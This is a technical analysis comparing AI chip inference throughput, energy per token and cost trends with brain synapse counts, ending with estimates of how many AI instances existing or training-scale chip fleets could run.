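MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark to which chipmakers submit their own results. In its offline test, no users are waiting and the system can process questions in whatever order is fastest. In its server test, requests arrive at irregular times and must be answered within a time limit. For version 6.0, published in April 2026, NVIDIA lists 2,494,310 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test and 1,555,110 in the server test. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* attributes both results to a system of 288 GPUs in four GB300 NVL72 racks, or about 8,660 tokens per second per GPU offline and 5,400 in the server test.

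A smaller system had higher throughput per GPU. *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* gives NVIDIA's figures for each GPU of a GB300 NVL72 as 9,821 offline and 8,064 in the server test. If these come from a single rack, as they seem to, output per GPU fell by 12% offline and by a third in the server test when NVIDIA linked four racks. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns that results are hard to compare between companies because chipmakers choose different models, systems and tests to show off their products.

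SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark called InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, that tests each system at many speeds per user. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison* gives 12,350 tokens per second per chip for the GB300 rack when each user receives 95 tokens per second. The test uses 4-bit weights, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

These totals include prompt tokens. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* uses the same throughput figure to calculate a price per million "total tokens". With eight prompt tokens for every generated token, each chip generates about 1,370 tokens per second, enough for 14 users rather than the 130 implied by the total.

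InferenceX also has a test that replays the sessions of AI coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 GB200 vs GB300* reports that a GB300 chip processes 30,421 tokens per second in this test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model with 1.6 trillion weights, while each user receives 111 tokens per second. The total is higher because an agent sends its growing history back to the model at every turn, and the system takes most of that history from the cache instead of recomputing it. Long-running AI workers would use the hardware similarly, so tokens per second could become a poor measure of how much computing they need.

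### Converting tokens to synapse-equivalents

The number of weight uses per second on a GPU equals the tokens it processes per second multiplied by the model's active parameters. Each GPU generating DeepSeek's output processes 1,850 tokens per second with 37 billion active parameters, which gives 6.8 × 10¹³ weight uses per second. If one weight use counts as one synaptic event and each synapse carries one event per second, the GPU is equivalent to 68 trillion synapses. At 100 events per second, the rate Cannell assumed for dense hardware, it is equivalent to 0.68 trillion.

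The table gives the same conversion for the newer racks. It includes an 8-bit result from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 GB200 vs H100*, in which each chip of a GB200 rack processes 6,310 tokens per second and each user receives 54 tokens per second. The last column counts two operations each time a weight is used. For the Blackwell racks, the peak is the B200's dense 8-bit speed, and 4-bit arithmetic is assumed to be at least twice as fast.

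| System | Tokens per second per GPU | Weight-uses per second | Synapse-equivalents at one use per second | At 100 uses per second | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, H800, writing only | 1,850 | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 68 trillion | 0.68 trillion | 7% |
| GB200 rack, 8-bit, InferenceX | 6,310, mostly read | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 230 trillion | 2.3 trillion | About 10% |
| Four GB300 racks, MLPerf offline | 8,660 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 320 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 14% if 8-bit, 7% or less if 4-bit |
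| GB300 rack, 4-bit, InferenceX | 12,350, mostly read | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 460 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 10% or less |

If each synapse is used once per second, a GB300 chip performs as many weight-uses per second as there are synaptic events in two brains with 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses each. But that total is summed over many conversations that share one set of weights, and the chip doesn't hold enough weights for even one such brain.

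A single conversation, or instance, is a better unit for comparison with a brain. At 21 tokens per second, with one weight in 18 active for each token, DeepSeek-R1 uses each stored weight an average of 1.2 times per second, which happens to be close to the brain's average firing rate. By this count, one instance is equivalent to 0.67 trillion synapses running at roughly biological speed, or about 1/150 of a network with 10¹⁴ synapses. DeepSeek's service ran 51 such instances per GPU. If a mixture of experts with 10¹⁴ weights ran just as efficiently and activated the same fraction of them, it would need about three H800s per instance. But the operator would need at least 1,250 H800s to hold the weights, even to run one instance.

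Each GPU in the Fudan brain simulation processed about 3.7 × 10⁸ synaptic events per second. An H800 running DeepSeek-R1 uses weights at nearly 200,000 times that rate. Most of the difference comes from dense tables and batching, and only a little from the H800 being a newer chip.

### Where the other 90% of the arithmetic goes

At two operations per weight, an H800 running at its full 8-bit speed could generate about 26,700 tokens per second, but DeepSeek got 1,850 per GPU. Prefill came closer to the limit, as expected, processing 4,026 new tokens per second per GPU, or 15% of peak. Over the whole service, the GPUs used about 10% of their arithmetic capacity to multiply by weights.

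Tests on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, help show when arithmetic limits throughput. The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a sixth of the H800's 1,979 trillion. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that each server of eight H20s read 16,500 tokens per second (prefill) and wrote 5,700 (decode). Prefill therefore used just over half of the H20's peak arithmetic speed, and decode used 18%. The H20 wrote 38% as many tokens as the H800, but would have written less than a sixth as many if arithmetic had been the limit on decode.

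Most of the loss in throughput occurs when a system has to combine individual calculations for thousands of users on more than a hundred chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports separate tests of these calculations. Huawei's program for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers reached 77% to 83% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Its attention program reached 84% of the chip's peak memory bandwidth, compared with 90% for DeepSeek's attention program on an H800.

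Communication between GPUs causes part of the loss. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that the model selects experts separately for every token at every layer, and these are usually on other GPUs. Sending tokens to their experts and collecting the results took about 36% of the time per step in Huawei's test of the Ascend 910C, on a machine with unusually fast links. DeepSeek hides some of this delay by splitting the users into two batches, so a GPU can process one batch while the other's data is in transit.

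Some experts also receive more work than others, so the chips that hold them finish later. Both SGLang and Huawei's software would process prompts about 18% faster if the work were spread perfectly evenly, according to estimates in the Huawei paper.

Counting active parameters also leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which compares each new token with the conversation so far. DeepSeek's service ran attention in 16-bit numbers, at half the chip's 8-bit speed. Zhao and colleagues write that attention usually takes up most of the running time in long conversations. So a utilisation of 10% doesn't mean that better software could make the same GPUs ten times as productive.

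At 10% utilisation, each copy of a dense network with 10¹⁴ weights would need an average of 20 B200s, up from the earlier average of two. A dense network might achieve higher utilisation because it doesn't route tokens between experts, but its chips would still have to exchange data at every layer.

### Many slow instances or a few fast ones

An operator can make each instance faster by running fewer instances on a chip. Each step then involves less arithmetic, fewer caches to read and fewer messages to send. But the chip still has to read the weights and wait for data from other chips at every step, so it produces fewer tokens in total.

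The Huawei paper measured this on the Ascend 910, running DeepSeek-R1 with 4,096-token prompts and 256-token answers. The table shows its results alongside those for the GB300 rack, with prompt tokens subtracted from the SemiAnalysis totals.

| Chip | Tokens per second for each instance | Written tokens per second per chip | Instances per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 20 | 1,943 | 96 |
| Ascend 910 | 41 | 974 | 24 |
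| Ascend 910 | 67 | 538 | 8 |
| GB300 | 95 | 1,370 | 14 |
| GB300 | 167 | 530 | 3.2 |
| GB300 | 240 | 107 | 0.4 |

The two chips aren't directly comparable, because Huawei used other chips for prefill and didn't count them. In Huawei's tests, the system also guessed one extra token at each step and checked it in the next. The engineers assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right, which gives an average of 1.7 tokens per step, but each step takes 44% longer. Real speeds would be lower if users' text were harder to predict.

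On both chips, speeding up each instance reduces the number of instances by a much larger factor. Making each instance about three times as fast on the Ascend cuts their number to a twelfth. On the GB300, raising each instance's speed from 95 to 240 tokens per second cuts the number by a factor of 32. A company with 100,000 GB300 chips could run about 1.4 million instances at 95 tokens per second or 45,000 at 240.

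Longer conversations also reduce the number of instances. In Huawei's tests with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the chip had room for 128 users, compared with 96 when conversations were longer, and generated 2,733 tokens per second.

NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* reports that a server with eight Blackwell GPUs can generate over 250 tokens per second for one user, or over 30,000 per second in total for many users. Running one instance alone produces less than a hundredth as much text as serving many users on the same hardware.

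A single instance runs much more slowly than memory bandwidth would allow. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, enough to fetch the 37 billion active weights about 1,700 times per second at one byte each. The server reached around 250 because each of the model's 61 layers involves short waits for memory and for other chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* points out that memory bandwidth has doubled or tripled with each generation of GPU, while the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved. Software can remove some of the waiting. TileRT, which combines all the steps of decoding into one continuous program, reached 500 tokens per second for one user on a B200 server running a model of 744 billion weights.

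The links between chips strongly affect how many fast instances an operator can run. Zhao and colleagues calculated the highest speed that communication would allow for a model like theirs. They assumed that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each token, as about 7,000 numbers, to nine experts. At one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, the transfer takes 121 microseconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second. With two batches and 61 layers, the total is 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. Over the links inside a GB200 rack, which carry 900 gigabytes per second, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

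No system has come near 1,200 tokens per second with this model in these tests, but measurements clearly show the effect of the links. SemiAnalysis compared GB200 racks with B200 servers, which have chips of the same generation but were joined by ordinary network cables. The racks processed up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU when each user received 125 tokens per second. A GPU running slow instances can do other work while it waits for data, but at higher speeds it has too little other work to fill the time.

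### Chips that keep weights beside the arithmetic

Some companies avoid slow reads from separate memory chips by storing the weights on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits. IBM's NorthPole, a research chip of this kind, has 256 small cores, each with its own memory. Together they can read 13 terabytes per second, which is more than a B200 can read from its main memory, even though IBM made NorthPole with a much older manufacturing process. But the cores have only 192 megabytes of memory in total.

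In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues describe a server with 16 NorthPole chips that runs a language model with 3 billion 4-bit weights. Each of the model's 14 layers runs on its own chip, and the other two chips handle the output. The server generates 28,356 tokens per second for 28 simultaneous users, or about 1,000 per user. The 16 cards draw 672 watts in total, slightly less than one H100.

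An H100 running the same model for one user took 2.5 milliseconds per token, compared with just under one for NorthPole, and used 73 times as much energy per token. GPUs are inefficient with only one user, so this comparison is unfavourable to the H100. With 16 users, the H100 generated nearly twice as many tokens per second as one NorthPole card and used about nine times as much energy per token. The most efficient GPU tested, a small L4 with 64 users, used 2.2 times as much energy per token as NorthPole, but each user waited 47 times as long for a token. The researchers assumed that a GPU draws the same power however many users it has, which may make GPUs look less efficient than they are.

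NorthPole's energy advantage over GPUs may disappear with a large model and many more users. The NorthPole server uses weights about 1.3 × 10¹¹ times per second per watt, compared with 1.0 × 10¹¹ for DeepSeek's H800s, assuming each draws 700 watts like an H100. The models and number formats differ, so the two figures can be treated as roughly equal here.

Memory is a bigger problem for brain-sized networks. Each NorthPole card in the test held about 190 million weights, so 10¹⁴ weights would require more than 500,000 cards, drawing about 22 megawatts. Groq's chips have more memory than NorthPole, but 10¹⁴ one-byte weights would still require about 200,000 of them. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which leaves room for much more memory beside the circuits, but that memory costs far more per byte than a GPU's attached memory. These designs are best for operators who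 want a few very fast instances of a small or medium-sized model.

### Watts per instance

At 700 watts and 51 conversations per GPU, each instance in DeepSeek's service used about 14 watts while generating 21 tokens per second. The rest of the server and the cooling might raise this to about 25 watts, compared with about 20 watts for the human brain.

People talk much more slowly than that, at 100 to 300 words per minute according to *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025). At 200 words per minute, or about 4.4 tokens per second, an instance in DeepSeek's service would need 3 watts of GPU power on average. Reading at the same speed would take less than 1 watt, because processing input (prefill) is more efficient than generating text. The brain's 20 watts work out to 4.5 joules per token of speech, compared with 0.65 for the GPU. The paper assumes two tokens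 per word, which lowers the brain's figure to 3 joules, and finds that language models can match or beat people on energy per token even on an older GPU.

These low figures depend on batching. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a vendor's test of a later DeepSeek model on eight H20s, gives 5.16 kilowatt-hours per million tokens with one user and 0.73 with 64. With one user, the instance drew between 700 and 1,400 watts, depending on whether the million includes tokens read as well as written. With 64 users, each instance drew about 36 to 45 watts and wrote 13.5 tokens per second. Power per instance also rises with speed. If a GB300 draws the 1.7 kilowatts that SemiAnalysis estimates for a B200 with its cooling and other equipment, an instance uses about 120 watts at 95 tokens per second and nearly 4 kilowatts at 240.

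An objection to all these comparisons is that a token isn't a fixed amount of thought. Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that measuring energy per token assumes language is a necessary basis for thinking. A person may think for an hour, much of it without words, before writing one sentence, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving a one-line answer. The brain's 20 watts also power sight, balance and movement. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that the senses can produce about 2 gigabytes of information per second, from which people choose actions at about 10 bits per second. A language model, by contrast, gets text that somebody has already prepared.

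Comparing energy per synaptic event gives a very different result. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. That figure requires 500 trillion synapses, so the paper's 500 billion is probably a misprint. With 200 to 300 trillion synapses, the same calculation gives 7 to 10 trillion operations per second per watt. DeepSeek's H800s used weights 0.1 trillion times per second per watt, so by this measure the brain is 70 to 100 times as efficient.

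The model uses less energy per token than a brain only because it does far less computation for each one. It uses 37 billion weights to produce a token. A brain with 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active once a second, has about 45 trillion synaptic events in the time it takes a person to say a token, over 1,000 times as many. The low wattage of an AI instance is a fair measure of the power needed for human-level writing if most of those events have nothing to do with the sentence. But if the quality of the sentence depends on them, a model that could do the same work might need far more computation per token, or far more tokens.

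## How fast throughput per GPU and per dollar has grown

Estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run range from 40% a year to 900-fold a year. They differ partly because several kinds of progress happen at once. Newer chips do more arithmetic and hold more data, though they also cost more. Engineers store weights in fewer bits and write programs that leave less of each chip idle. AI developers also train smaller models that match the test scores of older, larger ones. Only some of these gains would make a network with 10¹⁴ weights cheaper to run.

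### Arithmetic and memory per chip

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted growth rates to the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025. The last column of the table shows the growth over ten years at each rate.

| Per GPU | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.4 years | 127-fold |
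| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years | 8-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8-fold |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | 4-fold |
| Power | 5% | 15 years | 1.6-fold |

If we count only the best chip of each year, memory and bandwidth grew by about 30% a year and arithmetic speed by 69%. An earlier study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found slower growth but a similar gap between arithmetic speed and the other two. Among 47 chips common in machine learning between 2010 and 2023, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years (90% range 2.1 to 2.6), memory every 4 (3 to 6) and bandwidth every 4 (3 to 5).

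The two studies' growth rates for arithmetic speed differ mostly because they measured different circuits. Epoch AI tracked 32-bit calculations on a chip's general-purpose circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues used whichever circuits were fastest, including the tensor cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 for multiplying tables of numbers. For chips made before 2016, which had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, they used the 32-bit speed. Their series therefore includes two one-time changes, the switch to 16-bit arithmetic and the addition of tensor cores, which together made chips about ten times as fast. Without that factor of ten, growth from 2007 to 2025 comes to about 43% a year.

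Memory also had a one-time improvement in 2016, when Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the chip. Among chips with HBM, capacity has grown by 32% a year and bandwidth by 27%. The gap between arithmetic and memory is therefore probably narrower now than the long-run rates suggest, but the step from the B200 to Rubin showed that it hasn't closed.

At the long-run rates, the number of chips needed to hold a brain-sized network of 10¹⁴ weights falls eightfold in ten years, while the number needed to do the arithmetic for each copy falls 127-fold. The operator then has to run about 16 times as many copies to keep the hardware busy, so copies are cheap only when run at a larger and larger scale.

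A single copy gains little speed, because if memory capacity and bandwidth grow at the same rate, the number of times a chip can read its whole memory each second hardly changes. Recent chips have done somewhat better than the trend. The A100 of 2020 can read its whole memory 25 times a second, the B200 44 times and Rubin 67 times.

Links between chips have improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that the standard connection, PCI Express, rose from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, doubling every six years. Nvidia's NVLink rose from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 3,000 on Rubin, or about 35% a year. A network that fits inside one group of NVLink-connected chips has therefore gained much more than one spread across many groups.

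### Arithmetic and memory per dollar

Chips have become more expensive as well as faster, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance per chip. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power buyers got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, using sales and prices for 24 chips. It measured computing power in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each number, so that switching to shorter numbers would not by itself count as an improvement. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave that rate in November 2026.

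Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, when most buyers were still choosing the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell chips. A growth estimate based on one or two years therefore depends heavily on whether a new chip generation arrived during that time.

These prices also include profit. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google designs the TPU itself and pays only its manufacturing partners, while a buyer of the GB300 also pays Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia halved its prices, the GB300's performance per dollar would double without any change in the hardware. The figures also cover only the chips, not the servers, buildings or electricity.

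Memory has become cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew by 41% a year between 2007 and 2025, while memory capacity per dollar grew by 9% and bandwidth per dollar by 8%. At those rates, arithmetic per dollar doubles every two years and memory capacity per dollar every eight. They used launch prices without adjusting for inflation, so the real improvement is slightly faster.

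The cost of the smallest cluster that can run a network of 10¹⁴ weights therefore halves about every eight years. If hundreds of copies share weights, the cost per copy can fall much faster. If each copy learns separately and needs its own weights, its cost follows the price of memory, and ten years of progress at these rates would cut it by a factor of only about 2.4.

### Shorter numbers

Storing weights in fewer bits is one of the few improvements that help with all three of a GPU's limits, which are memory, bandwidth and processing speed. A 4-bit weight takes up about a quarter of the memory and bandwidth of a 16-bit weight, and the chip can process it faster. Epoch AI found in 2023 that chips ran on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times with 4-bit numbers. Part of that gain comes from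 the tensor cores' specialised circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues use a rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, although the B300 does about three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones.

The number of synapse-equivalents that fit on one GPU grew 61-fold between 2017 and 2025. Nvidia's best data-centre chip of 2017, the V100, had 16 gigabytes of memory and could hold 8 billion 16-bit weights. The B300 of 2025 has 270 gigabytes and can hold about 490 billion weights in Nvidia's 4-bit format. Memory grew 17-fold, and the shorter numbers allow 3.6 times as many weights per gigabyte. Storing a network of 10¹⁴ weights would have taken 12,500 V100s, compared with about 206 B300s.

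This source of growth is nearly used up, since engineers can halve 4 bits only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress that compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. This comparison gives a growth rate nearly double theirs.

The limit may come sooner for a brain-like network. If a synapse stores 4.7 bits, a 4-bit weight already loses a little information. Training also often needs more precise numbers than running a finished model does, because a small correction to a weight can vanish when the computer rounds the result to one of the 16 values that 4 bits allow. A network that kept learning while it worked might have to store its weights in 8 or 16 bits, which would cancel much of the recent gain.

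### Software and larger racks

Repeating a test on the same chip is the clearest way to measure progress in software. In the MLPerf round of September 2025, NVIDIA's GB300 rack processed 5,842 tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test and 2,907 in the server test. In the April 2026 round, the same type of rack reached 9,821 and 8,064. Software had increased throughput by a factor of 1.7 in the offline test and 2.8 in the server test within seven months.

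The server test improved more because the early software handled irregular requests badly. Server throughput rose from half of offline throughput in the first round to 82% in the second. Closing the remaining gap would therefore raise server throughput by only another 22%. Gains like these are largest soon after a new chip or model appears and shrink as programmers remove the obvious waste. NVIDIA's claim of a fivefold fall in the cost of running GPT-OSS-120B on Blackwell also covers the period just after launch.

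Software changes so quickly that a single measurement soon goes out of date. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) therefore run their benchmark continuously on hundreds of chips, as they describe in *InferenceX v2*. Comparing an old chip running mature software with a new chip running early software would understate the progress in hardware.

Some gains come from the way chips work together in a rack. Epoch AI's index measures how many requests a chip can serve when AI agents work through long tasks, with 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this index, and a Rubin chip has 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The GB300 has only about twice the H200's memory and less than twice its bandwidth, so much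 of the eightfold gain must come from faster links and 4-bit arithmetic.

The index is calculated from specifications. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. In *NVIDIA Achieves Leading Agentic Coding Performance*, NVIDIA claims a larger gain, with a GB300 rack serving up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. That result is for one model at one required speed. The factor would probably be smaller for agents that can run more slowly, because the earlier comparison of GB200 racks with ordinary servers found that racks have the greatest advantage when each user needs fast answers.

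### Smaller models with the same abilities

Developers can also reduce the computation that a task requires. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, in a version from 2024, estimated that better training methods had the same effect on language models as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the training computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

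That is an estimate for training, and the saving in running costs can be smaller. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. If a developer reduces both by the same factor, a ninefold saving in training computation makes the model only three times smaller, and so only three times cheaper per token. On this assumption, the estimate implies that running costs fall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 a year. Developers can do better by training a small model on far more text, or on the answers of a larger model, which makes training less efficient but every later use cheaper.

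Sparse models also save arithmetic, by using only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model released six months after LLaMA-3.1 405B and generally stronger, uses one-eleventh as many weights per token but stores 1.7 times as many in total, so running even one instance takes more memory.

### Prices per token, per score and per task

Prices reflect all these factors plus the seller's profit. The simplest of several ways to measure them is to track what companies charge per million tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. Even at the faster rate, a 600-fold fall would take about ten years, so the overall drop probably reflects changes in the kinds of model on sale as well as falling prices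 within each kind.

A token from a better model is worth more, however. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two ways of allowing for this, using prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The first follows each existing model from month to month. Those prices fell by only about 7% a year, because companies seldom cut a model's price and usually release a better model at a similar price instead. The second estimates how price depended on ability in each month. By this measure, the price of a constant level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

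Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the smaller versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, although the margin of error is wide.

Other researchers find much faster price declines when they track only the cheapest model that reaches a chosen test score. Epoch AI examined six benchmarks over three years and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The median was 50-fold a year, or 200-fold in the data since January 2024. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

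In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also cite a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. The measured rate of decline can therefore differ by nearly a factor of eight between tests, even with the same method.

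Zhu's figure is much lower because it covers the whole market, including expensive models whose prices hardly changed. An operator running many AI workers would choose the cheapest model that can do the job, so the price declines for a fixed score are more relevant to the number of instances. But two models with the same score may not be equally capable. A small model may have been trained on the test questions, or very similar ones, and do worse at real work.

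Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that link older and newer models and found signs of such contamination in six. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it roughly halved the estimated rate of price decline under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, because the newer models no longer seemed so far ahead. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

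A finished task is the most useful unit for comparing AI with human labour, and the hardest to measure. Models that reason at length write many more tokens for each answer, so the cost of a task can rise while the price of a token falls. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a 2026 Epoch AI report, which found that the cost of answering one question from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 for models that score at least 81.25%. A multiple-choice question is a very small task, so the result may not apply to work that takes hours.

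Zhu's data don't show a decline in cost per task after allowing for quality. The intervals for the change in cost per task all include zero, as do those for the difference between the per-task and per-token rates. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's result, because Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model needs, from mid-2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's data on the cheapest way to reach each score.

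Prices can also move differently from costs. Zhu used list prices, which leave out discounts for large customers. Epoch AI expects that a chip shortage could raise the price of the best models even while the cost of running them falls. To reduce the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which face strong competition because any company can host them. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given score about threefold each year.

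A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year and hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49, everything else accounts for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. That remainder includes better models, lower-precision number formats, serving software and changes in profit margins, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

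### The price of a new ability in its first year

The cost of a difficult task can fall especially steeply just after an AI system first manages it. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 had solved 87.5% of the puzzles. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, writing about 57 million tokens. The foundation later estimated the cost at about $4,500 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 it had paid people.

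A year later, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 390, to a little more than twice what a person charged. At the average rate of 1.49 times a year, cheaper hardware accounts for very little of this drop, and the remaining factor of about 260 must come from better models, fewer tokens and changes in pricing.

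The starting point makes the fall look larger. OpenAI never sold the version of o3 used in the first test, so its price is only an estimate. The test also used a very inefficient setting. With 172 times less computation, the same model had solved 75.7% of the puzzles, at about $20 each by the foundation's first estimate. Most of the $4,500 therefore paid for the last 12 percentage points. Measured from the cheaper setting, the year's progress was mainly a higher score at a somewhat lower price.

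Still, developers often reach a new level of ability by spending far more computation per task than customers would pay for. If the first AI able to do a person's job relied on thousands of parallel attempts, a company could run few instances of it at first, but the same chips might run hundreds of times as many within a year or so.

### Gains that would carry over to a brain-like network

These savings apply to a brain-like network only if it has the features they depend on. The table assumes a network with 10¹⁴ separate weights.

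| Source of growth | Rate | Effect on a network of 10¹⁴ weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per dollar | 1.49 times a year (1.36 to 1.66), 2023–2025 | Lowers the cost per copy if many copies share weights |
| Memory per dollar | 1.09 times a year, 2007–2025 | Lowers the cost of the smallest cluster and of copies that learn separately |
| Shorter numbers | About 3.6 times, once, from 16 bits to 4 | Helps fully only if the weights stay fixed |
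| Serving software | 1.7 to 2.8 times in seven months on one chip | Partly, if the network is dense |
| Better algorithms | About 3 times a year for a given score | None while the number of weights stays the same |

Some of the software developed for language models would also be useful for other neural networks. Faster programs for multiplying dense matrices and sending data between chips would help any large layered network. Compressing the KV cache helps only models that have one, and guessing several tokens ahead works only for models that output tokens.

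A simulation of spiking neurons would benefit even less, because it spends most of its time accessing scattered memory and sending small messages. Newer chips hardly sped up the model of monkey cortex, so better communication software would probably help such a simulation more than another doubling of arithmetic speed.

How much the largest factor, better algorithms, lowers costs depends on whether a smaller network that does the same work counts as the same AI. Most of the fall in language-model prices seems to have come from switching to such smaller networks, which doesn't help someone who wants to run a particular network of 10¹⁴ weights. If human-level ability turns out to require about as many separate weights as the brain has synapses, running costs would fall only as fast as hardware improves. If a smaller network can learn to do the same work, they could fall several times faster,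 though the price data cover only a few years and are mostly based on short tests.

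## Calculations of how many AI instances existing chips could run

Researchers estimate how many AI instances a fleet of chips could run by dividing the fleet's total output by the output of one instance. Both must be in the same unit, such as tokens per second, FLOP/s or dollars per hour. If a company's chips can generate 3 million tokens per second and each instance generates 10, the company can run 300,000 instances.

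Most forecasters want to know how much human work those instances could do, so they divide the chips' total computing power by the amount one human-equivalent uses. A human-equivalent is the amount of AI needed to do one person's work, which can be much more or less than one instance. An instance that works around the clock at ten times a person's speed might replace dozens of employees, but one that needs a hundred attempts at every task might not replace any. Published counts range from thousands to billions, and they assume different chip fleets, models and definitions of a day's work.

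### Running copies on the chips that trained the model

Several well-known calculations estimate how many copies of a model a developer could run on its training chips once training ends. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this calculation for a human-level AI arriving around 2036 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He drew on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the brain to estimate how much computation such an AI might need. Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The training computation could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is the same as running 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

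No company has enough chips to perform 10³⁰ FLOP in a year. That would take about 32 million H100s running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The number of copies is also sensitive to the compute needed to run each one, which Karnofsky set at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that input to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s reduces the total to 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using all of Cotra's central estimates would raise his total, because they also imply a much larger training run.

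In 2023 Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, applied the method to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He assumed that training it took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which requires 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP per token, the same chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies each writing 10 tokens per second. In an interview he gave this speed as 10 words per second, which is about 13 tokens per second and would reduce the count to 225,000.

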